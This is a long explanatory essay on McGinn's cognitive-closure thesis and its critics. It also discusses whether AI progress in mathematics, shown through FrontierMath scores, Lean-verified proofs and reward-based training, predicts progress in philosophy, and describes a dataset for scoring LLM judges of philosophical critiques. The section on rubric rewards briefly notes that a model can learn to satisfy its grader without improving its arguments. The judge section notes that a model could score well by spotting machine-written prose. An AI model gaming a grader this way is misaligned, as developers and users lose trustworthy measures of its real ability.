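For line 4, McGinn asks readers to imagine seeing a feature of the brain that would explain consciousness. He expects them to fail, because the senses present things in space, and spatial features seem to be the wrong kind of thing to explain an experience. By contrast, people can understand how the arrangement of water molecules makes water liquid, because both the liquid and its molecules are in space.

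Line 5 is needed because scientists regularly discover things they can't perceive. McGinn accepts this, but thinks they form concepts of these things by extending what they observe. For instance, they think of a molecule as a much smaller object of the same general kind as the objects around them. He also argues that physical data never require more than physical explanations. A scientist can explain why a nerve cell fired without mentioning pain, so she doesn't need the property that explains pain.

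If the argument works, the link between brain and consciousness seems miraculous only because of our own limits. McGinn thinks it is no more remarkable in itself than the link between the liver and bile. He suspects that the true theory is fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He concludes that a large increase in general intelligence would not help us find it, because the obstacle is the type of concept required. Our descendants could have much bigger brains and still be baffled if they formed their concepts of the brain and the mind in the same way we do. For this problem, he rejects the carry-over claim, but his argument does not affect the same-capacity claim.

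### Testing the steps

Someone can reject line 1 without believing in miracles. Physicists accept that explanation stops at some basic laws, and the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that basic laws also connect physical processes with experience. If he is right, there may be no hidden property that our minds are unable to grasp.

The support for line 4 is mostly a failure of imagination. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis expresses an intuition rather than a proper argument and rests on a naive empiricism. Such failures have misled people before. A naturalist in 1700 probably couldn't have imagined anything inside an acorn that would explain how it grows into an oak.

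Line 5 fits molecules better than it fits much of modern physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, and physicists arrived at this idea through mathematics, not by picturing a very small pebble. McGinn himself remarks that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either perception or introspection. He says this to explain how a very different mind might solve the problem, but humans already form concepts this way, which is a reason to doubt line 2.

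McGinn also defends line 5 by arguing that scientists, however creative, will invent only the concepts they need to explain their data, and that data about the brain do not include consciousness. But this treats data about the brain and data about experience separately. An experimenter can record a volunteer's brain activity while the volunteer describes what she sees, then look for a theory that explains how the activity and the experience are related. Consciousness is part of what this theory has to explain from the start. McGinn argues that neither introspection alone nor inference from perception alone will reveal *P*, but it doesn't follow that inference from both together must fail. He also accepts that people can understand a connection between two things they know through different faculties, as when they see one and touch the other.

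The argument therefore makes closure a serious possibility but does not prove it. By 1993 McGinn claimed little more than that, presenting his wider theory as a hypothesis that deserved respect rather than belief.

### Parts and rules

McGinn (1993) sets out that wider theory in *Problems in Philosophy*, extending closure to the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. He had changed his mind about free will, having thought in 1989 that the concept was simply incoherent.

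McGinn conjectures that people understand a subject by dividing it into simple elements and finding the rules for combining them. Atoms make up bodies, words make up sentences, and lines and planes make up geometrical figures. He calls this pattern "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Consciousness does not fit the pattern, because a sensation does not seem to be built from nerve cells as a sentence is built from words. In 1994 he traced the pattern to language, in which a limited stock of words yields an unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky had suggested that people's grasp of numbers might have grown out of this feature of language. McGinn adds that the same feature, combined with the spatial character of vision, could have given people the means to do physics.

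McGinn illustrates the idea with imaginary creatures who cannot conceive of gaps inside objects. They understand the space between two stones, but have to think of each stone as solid all the way through. It would deeply puzzle them that anything can be cut or squeezed. Some might call it a miracle, and others might deny that it really happens, although elementary atomic theory explains it. He thinks human philosophers are in a similar position when they call consciousness irreducible or deny that it exists.

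On this view, people do philosophy with the same reason they use elsewhere, not with a special faculty. McGinn thinks this ability evolved to let them adjust their beliefs and behaviour when circumstances changed. Philosophical questions are hard because it is poorly suited to them, much as human arms are poorly suited to flying. "Philosophy" would then just be a label for the questions our minds are poorly suited to answer, which is another possible reason why it has so many unsolved questions.

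Turing's analysis of computation, one of the clearest successes of twentieth-century philosophy, supports the conjecture because he broke a clerk's work into simple steps connected by rules. But McGinn concedes that quantum physics does not fit this pattern, and suggests that Newton's force of gravity may not either. Physicists have very accurate theories of both, so humans can develop theories of subjects that do not fit the pattern.

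The conjecture also excludes questions of ethics and politics. McGinn puts these in a separate class, which he calls "issues". People may dispute them, but a scientific theory is the wrong kind of answer. He therefore does not use closure to explain why philosophers disagree about a promise made to a robber.

### Understanding the question

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so electrons don't puzzle it. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will, at least well enough to know what baffles them. Dennett also argued from Chomsky's own work that if people can in principle understand all the infinitely many sentences of English, they should be able to understand whichever series of sentences best states the solution.

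McGinn had already described a mind that can ask a question without being able to understand the answer. David Hume believed that every human idea is a copy of something a person has sensed or felt. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that a mind limited to such ideas is possible. It could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could not understand the answer because it could never think about atoms. Young children also often ask questions whose answers they cannot yet understand, although they usually can when they are older.

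A mysterian, as philosophers call someone who believes in closure, can also answer the argument about sentences. The solution might need a word for *P*, and there may be no English word for it that anyone can understand. A man born blind can follow the grammar of "the curtain is scarlet" without knowing what scarlet looks like. Dennett is right that a monkey's inability to understand electrons is a poor model for people's puzzlement about consciousness, but he hasn't shown that everyone who can ask a question can understand its answer.

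### One brain and many tools

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People understand part of the world when they have a connected set of accurate representations of it, and they understand a theory when they grasp it intuitively. Each can occur without the other. Astronomers once had a firm grasp of the false theory that the sun goes round the Earth. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, yet many of them admit they can't make intuitive sense of superposition.

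Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only intuitive grasp. McGinn describes spinning heads, bafflement and a sense of magic. Even if people are bound to feel this way about the true theory of consciousness, they might still discover it, test it and have good reason to believe it.

McGinn considered a similar suggestion in 1989, that people might already have the explanation but fail to recognise it because they know the brain through perception and consciousness through introspection. He replied that if God revealed the explanation to us, we would no longer be puzzled. This assumes that we would understand it. A mysterian could say that an explanation must make the connection between brain and consciousness intelligible, and that a formula which correctly predicted every experience from the state of the brain would only describe that connection more precisely. Vlerick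 and Boudry would count such a formula as progress towards a true theory, provided it belonged to a coherent and accurate account. The two sides therefore partly disagree about what would count as solving the problem. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge that they have refuted only McGinn's argument, and that human minds may still be closed to some things.

A related objection is that people rarely think with their brains alone. They write things down, invent notation, build instruments and divide the work among colleagues. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue in *The end of science?* (2020) that people can combine these aids in endless ways, so anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should have to show that no combination would bring us closer to solving it. McGinn's comparison with flight helps their case, because people cannot fly unaided but have built aircraft.

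Mysterians can reply that tools such as notebooks and computers mostly let people remember more and calculate faster, whereas the difficulty McGinn describes is that people lack a certain kind of concept. But mathematical notation has also helped people form new kinds of concept, which weakens this reply. McGinn allowed in 1993 that philosophy might require "intellectual prostheses". Still, nobody could examine every possible combination of tools, so the mysterians' failure to do so is not evidence that some combination will work.

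### Minds built differently

Closure is relative to a kind of mind, so another kind might solve problems that people can't. McGinn suggests that creatures elsewhere might find consciousness easy to explain and digestion baffling. He thinks a mind could avoid our limitation only by forming its concepts of the brain and of consciousness independently of perception and introspection, roughly as people think about numbers. He leaves open whether such a mind is possible. The idea is in tension with his argument about bats, which assumes that a thinker must have a kind of experience before she can form the concept of it.

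In 1993 McGinn made the stranger suggestion that human genes may already contain the solution, because they carry instructions for building conscious organisms. But instructions can work without explaining anything, just as a cook can follow a bread recipe without knowing why dough rises. McGinn admits in a note that genes would work equally well if they specified only proteins, so their success is not good evidence that they contain a theory of consciousness.

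McGinn does not discuss language models, but his work suggests two reasons why they might inherit human limits. First, they learn from human writing, which would not contain the concept of *P* if no human has ever had it. Second, if our habit of thinking in parts and rules comes from the structure of language, a system that learns mainly from language could easily acquire it. Neither reason is conclusive. Physicists grew up with ordinary language and still formed concepts it lacked. A model that later learns by trial and error can also produce ideas absent from its training texts, though someone would still need a way to tell whether an idea about consciousness was right.

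A different mind might also find an answer that people could not follow. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) considers possible alien scientists whose representations of the world are unintelligible to us. He points out that this would not make any part of the world inaccessible to humans, who might represent the same facts in their own way. People could perhaps test an unintelligible theory of consciousness by its predictions, such as what a volunteer will report when a particular brain region is active. They might then have good reason to trust the theory but still be as puzzled as before.

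### Thinking about pain without feeling it

A machine with no experiences might have a different handicap, because it would not know consciousness from the inside as people do. McGinn remarks in a footnote that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the mind-body problem, even if it could appreciate other problems. Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a guest of Forethought, raises the same worry about AI, suggesting that a thinker may have to be conscious to understand consciousness well enough to learn facts about it. A system that has never felt pleasure or pain might also be unable to see that pleasure is desirable and pain is not.

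His first reply is that AI systems learn from human data and will probably pick up many human intuitions. Current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless, intense pain is bad. This reply is reasonable where people's shared judgement is enough. People born unable to feel pain can still learn from others that it is bad and take it into account in their decisions. The reply is less convincing for questions on which people disagree, such as how much mild pain it would take to outweigh a brief agony. A system that only reproduces human intuitions will reproduce the disagreement too, and if it has never felt pain, it has no experience of its own to check those intuitions against.

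The second reply is that if philosophy requires consciousness, people should build conscious AI systems and have them do the philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even philosophers who think consciousness depends on what a system is made of usually allow that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious. This plan is still possible if McGinn is right about closure, since evolution produced conscious animals without anyone understanding how. But people would have trouble telling whether they had succeeded, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and McGinn thinks we cannot have the theory that would settle the matter.

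## Mathematics by AI systems and what it predicts for philosophy

Mathematicians and philosophers can both do much of their work without experiments or fieldwork, and both build long arguments and look for counterexamples. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since 2025. If the carry-over claim is true, they should have improved at philosophy at a comparable rate. The reliability of that prediction depends on why the systems improved at mathematics.

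### From 5% to 97.6%

The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems on several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest group, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. The problems have definite answers, so nobody has to judge the reasoning.

| System | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
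| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The first and last figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

OpenAI, which makes all three named systems, paid for the problems and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back, which is evidence against the suspicion that this access raised its score. More important, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 or so successes were all among the roughly 30 problems that needed no change, it had already solved about 60% of those, and the last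 jump in the table is smaller than it looks.

These were also problems whose answers somebody knew. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom later chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

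### What people have checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

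About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. One of these results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver of the other possibilities, and the model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8. Other people have rerun the check.

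The remaining results are less secure. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One manuscript extends the kind of question Turing answered, asking whether any method can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. As of October, its argument depended on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

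A later case shows that experts can accept a computer-checked proof without fully understanding it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists compared the claim in the Lean file with the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

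A bigger claim followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, obtained with the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers have verified the proof but does not describe how, so this is weaker evidence than the Yang-Mills case. In the same article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says he is glad to have the result OpenAI proved in October, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, but doesn't know whether anybody understands the proof.

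### Attempt, check, reward

Developers can train a model on problems like these with verifiable rewards, so nobody has to read its work. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common version, the training algorithm then scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model doesn't change. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that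 the model solves some of the time.

The simplest check compares the final answer with a known one. This can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof. Written proofs need expert readers, as OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). A computer can check proofs written in Lean, which removes this need. On a Lean community forum (2025), one participant explained that earlier groups had generated large numbers of Lean problems and trained systems on them much as AlphaZero learned Go. Newer groups, the participant said, were teaching language models to write Lean directly so that a model could check each step as it went.

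Translating ordinary proofs into Lean used to take experts years, but models can now do much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. When the start-up Axiom Math translated another enormous proof, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor. Mathematicians had missed these errors, so translating proofs into Lean gives them feedback as well.

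### An argument about free will in Lean

Lean's checker accepts a proof if each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the one they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, for example, that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean file for OpenAI's solution to a problem about fluids did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

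Philosophers can write arguments in Lean too. Peter van Inwagen's best-known argument about free will goes roughly like this, where determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens:

1. Nobody has any choice about the distant past and the laws of nature.
2. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that anyone does.
3. If nobody has any choice about something, nobody has any choice about what it entails.
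4. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about anything they do.

Someone who translates these lines into symbols can use Lean to confirm that line 4 follows from the other three. But a philosopher who thinks people would have choices even if determinism were true can write a second proof, which starts from line 2 and the denial of line 4 and concludes that line 1 or line 3 is false. Lean will accept this proof too. Both proofs are valid, and the philosophers who defend them disagree about which starting points are true.

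Philosophers also dispute the translation. David Lewis argued that claims about being able to break a law of nature are ambiguous. A woman who keeps her hand still might have been able to raise it, and if she had raised it, under determinism some law would have been broken slightly beforehand. It doesn't follow that she could have broken a law by raising her hand. Anyone choosing a symbol for "has a choice about" has to decide which kind of ability it represents, and much of the debate is about that decision. In mathematics, the translation can take little work. The Lean statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

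A developer could reward a model whenever Lean accepts one of its philosophical proofs. The model would get better at working out what follows from what, which is valuable, but both proofs about free will would earn the same reward. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that reasoning in general may only make a thinker more coherent, so that someone who starts from false beliefs would end up with a consistent set of errors.

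He also points out that people know many things they cannot check, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the observable universe. A model might therefore know whether people have free will even if nothing can check its answer. But without a checker, developers can't use the method that worked so well in mathematics to make the model better at answering the question.

### Scores that rise together

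Some mathematical skill may still carry over to philosophy. Philosophers make logical mistakes, overlook counterexamples and lose track of long arguments, and a model that has learned to avoid these failings in mathematics might avoid them in philosophy too. Bentham's Bulldog adds that progress in philosophy could be quick because it needs no physical experiments.

Another reason is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Psychologists long ago found the same pattern in people's test scores. They describe it with a *general factor*, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores across many tests. Epoch AI similarly combines models' results on many benchmarks into one capabilities index. If a general ability underlies the scores, a model with more of it might also be better at philosophy.

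But scores can rise together for other reasons. Newer models are usually bigger, and developers have trained them longer on more subjects. Suppose release date accounts for 80% of the variation in mathematics scores and 80% of the variation in scores on medical advice. The two scores will then have a correlation of √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8 across all models, even if, among models released in the same month, those that are better at mathematics give no better medical advice. A general factor also summarises only the tests that went into it. Benchmarks need answers that someone can grade, so none of those tests can measure whether a model is right about free will.

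### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

An experiment can separate these explanations by training a model on mathematics alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Another went through the loop of attempts and rewards, with rewards based on the final answer. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

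| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and at following instructions, while the copy trained with rewards improved at least slightly on every test. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. Here too, models trained with rewards did better than those trained by imitation.

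To measure transfer, they divided a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained with rewards, they report a ratio of about 80% on the four other reasoning tests. Most of that comes from planning, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The gains were 35% in science, 37% in programming and 7% in health care. Without planning, the average gain is about 26%, against about 176% in mathematics, so the ratio falls to around 15%. Part of the gain in planning may also have little to do with reasoning, because a very low starting score can mean that a model hasn't learned to give its answers in the expected form.

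So mathematical training did help elsewhere, but mostly at a much lower rate than in mathematics, and the carry-over claim requires the rates to be comparable. The result might differ for the far larger systems of 2026. All the tests had answer keys and none was philosophical, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on questions where nobody agrees on the answers.

### Rewards from a rubric

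Developers who have no automatic check can have people write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and use another language model to score answers against it. For an essay on coerced promises, the rubric might give one point each for distinguishing an unwilling decision from no decision at all, discussing Hume's surgeon, and answering the best objection. The score replaces the 1 or 0 in the training loop.

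A rubric gives a model much more to learn from than a single overall mark, and it probably works well where experts agree on what a good answer contains, as doctors often do about medical advice. In philosophy, essays with opposite conclusions could both get full marks, as they can in exams. If the rubric gave a point for one of the conclusions, the model would learn the opinion of the people who wrote the rubric. Rising scores would show that the model had become better at producing what the rubric rewards. A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without improving the argument.

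### The continuum hypothesis

Lean cannot settle some mathematical questions either, and these are a better test of what to expect in philosophy. The best known is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers. His *continuum hypothesis* is that no set has a size between those two.

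Kurt Gödel proved in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn have checked both results in Lean. A Lean user can add the hypothesis or its denial as a new axiom, and Lean will check proofs from either. Anyone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has to argue for an axiom that settles it.

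In 1986 Chris Freiling used a thought experiment to make such an argument. A set is *countable* if it is no bigger than the set of whole numbers. Suppose someone has assigned a countable set of points to each point on a line.

1. A dart lands at random on a point *x*. A second dart, also thrown at random, is certain for practical purposes to miss the countable set assigned to *x*, because a countable set takes up no length.
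2. It makes no difference which dart came first, so the first dart should also miss the set assigned to *y*, the point where the second one lands.
3. So, however the sets were assigned, there are two points neither of which is in the other's set.

If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can arrange all the points in an unusual order in which each has only countably many before it. We can then assign each point the set containing itself and the points before it. Of any two points, the earlier one is in the later one's set, which contradicts line 3. Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false.

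Most set theorists are not persuaded. They reply that line 2 assumes that the set of pairs of points has a definite probability, and that if the hypothesis is true, it has none. Someone who finds the verdict about the darts obvious may answer that this is a further reason to reject the hypothesis. Like disputes about philosophical cases, this one is about how much a compelling judgement about an imaginary situation should count against a theory. Gödel thought that set theorists could also judge an axiom by its consequences, accepting it if it solved many problems and simplified existing proofs. Joel David Hamkins rejects the search for a single answer because he thinks that there are many equally real universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

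None of the AI results described above is an argument for a new axiom. In each case, people had already settled what would count as a solution. The absence of such arguments is weak evidence about what the models could do, because Lean could not have certified a good case for an axiom, and such a case might have attracted little notice. The models' strength so far also seems to be in using existing ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper presents its contribution as making two known methods compatible. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, contained ten results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting drew on recent work without properly citing it. However, some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions answered in October, and suspect that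 the model chose them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

Models could already help with part of Gödel's programme by deriving hundreds of consequences from a proposed axiom. If one of these were a contradiction, Lean would confirm the derivation and set theorists would reject the axiom. Otherwise, they would have a much longer list of consequences to consider, but they would still have to decide how much the attractive ones count in the axiom's favour.

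## Language models as judges of philosophical arguments

A developer may be able to find out whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one, even on a question like free will, where a proof checker such as Lean can't confirm the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this ability in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question by this definition, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, because researchers broadly agree on how to find out.

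The project depends on the premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could object that some acts, such as pushing the hiker, seem wrong to many people even when they have the best consequences. He could also object that the theory has problems if the amount of good at stake is infinite. Someone with no idea whether utilitarianism is true can still see that the hiker objection is more central, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but matters little if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues add that although philosophers have settled few of their large debates, the two sides often agree about which arguments are important.

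### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The dataset consists of positions, critiques of those positions, and experts' ratings of the critiques. One position is directed against the idea, usually credited to Hume, that statements about what *is* so never entail a statement about what someone *ought* to do:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
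3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and the position claims that lines 1 and 2 are purely descriptive.

One critique is that line 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because line 1 only reports a belief, and someone who thinks that nobody ought to do anything could accept the report. Another critique concerns line 2. The argument works only if line 2 covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, and in that case line 2 implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument's premises did include an "ought".

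The experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. The other scales cover clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. To rate overall quality, raters multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for factors such as insight and errors. Three experts rated both critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The table compares their ratings with the ones Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, gave the mistaken critique.

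| | Mistaken critique: experts | Mistaken critique: Claude Opus 4 | Good critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

In its written reasoning, Opus 4 noted that line 1 describes a belief, but then objected that the belief's content contains an "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

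The experts made a philosophical judgment when they gave the good critique full marks. A defender of the argument could reply that line 2 describes how accurate one woman's beliefs are, and yields a moral conclusion only when combined with a fact about what she believes. The fault in the other critique is easier to establish, because it confuses reporting a belief with sharing it.

### Scoring a judge

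Cooper and colleagues score a model mainly by whether it puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Suppose the human expert gave the better critique an overall rating of *h*₁ and the worse one *h*₂. The model's error on that pair is:

- 0 if it also rates the better critique higher
- (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / 2 if it rates them equally
- *h*₁ − *h*₂ if it rates the worse critique higher

Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 1.00 and the mistaken one 0.00. Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9, so Opus 4's error on the pair is 0 if it gave the good one more than 0.9, 0.5 if it gave exactly 0.9, and 1 if it gave less. If it reversed two critiques that Cooper had rated 0.45 and 0.43, the error would be only 0.02. The researchers average the errors over all the pairs for a position and then over all positions.

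A model can therefore overrate a terrible critique at no cost, provided it rates the good one even higher. A second measure catches such mistakes by comparing the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the size of the gap between the model's rating and the expert's, the error on a reasonably clear critique is:

0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

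Opus 4 agreed with Cooper about the mistaken critique's clarity, dead weight and single issue, so its error was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Its average error over the whole dataset was 0.242.

The table gives some of the ranking errors, which come from 856 pairs of critiques on 255 positions.

| Judge | Ranking error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | ± 0.016 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | ± 0.018 |
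| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | ± 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | ± 0.024 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | ± 0.016 |

A judge who guesses will lose half the available points on average, so a judge who got every pair backwards would score about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore lost roughly 23% of the available points and GPT-4o about 42%. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones, as the carry-over claim predicts. GPT-5 also came first on the second measure, but the order of the other models differs between the two measures. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12th of 42 models on ranking and 24th of 29 on the second measure.

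### One main rater

The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and 1,458 ratings from six people. Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, and the ranking errors compare models with her alone. A low error could mean that a model judges arguments well or that its taste is similar to hers.

Her colleagues' ratings give some idea of how personal Cooper's are. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average error against her first ratings was 0.139 on the second measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters also came closer to her ratings than GPT-5 did. However, Cooper rechecked some of her ratings where they differed most from the strongest models' ratings, which could have moved the dataset slightly towards the models' ratings.

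In a further test, four to six people independently rated the same critiques from a set of 52, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. The researchers asked them to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. Afterwards, each person's ratings differed from the group's average by 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's differed by 0.169. Some of the agreement must come from the discussion. But the raters also largely agreed about the strength of one critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true, which is good evidence that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions.

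One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the view that only other people's active interference can make someone unfree. The critique is based on a comparison between a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The argument is that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Oesterheld gave this critique 0.78 overall and Cooper gave it 0.35. To rate it, they had to decide how compelling they found the comparison, which is a case judgement. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions about such cases are often closely tied to the conclusions they accept. They found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than intuitions did, but they acknowledge that the result might have been different with other raters.

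The premise is therefore more secure for some arguments than for others. Experts can agree that a critique misreads one of the argument's premises or attacks a claim nobody made. But when a critique consists of an imagined case and an appeal to the reader's verdict on it, rating the critique may be almost as hard as answering the original question.

### Recognising who wrote a critique

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising machine prose and marking it down, without understanding any of the arguments. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell, so their ratings may have the same bias.

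The post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence about this from a later version of the dataset and another small Qwen model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Before any special training, the model made the opposite mistake. Among critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or below, it gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers deliberately included model-written critiques that earlier AI judges had overrated.

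The researchers then trained Qwen on a few hundred of the expert's ratings. On critiques it had not seen, the trained model never rated a very bad one 0.9 or higher, and it closed about half the gap in ranking error between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Rewording the critiques did not remove the improvement, as it should have if the model had merely learned to recognise certain turns of phrase. The researchers point out that a model could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. It could also have learned the expert's preferences along with better judgement, and a test against the same expert's ratings can't separate the two.

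This result also complicates the carry-over claim. In one experiment, longer training on only 262 critiques cut Qwen's ranking error from 0.1106 to 0.0532. Nobody had improved its general reasoning, so scores on this test can rise for reasons unrelated to general ability.

### Extra thinking

Many models can produce a long stretch of working before they answer, which developers call "thinking" or "reasoning". Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it.

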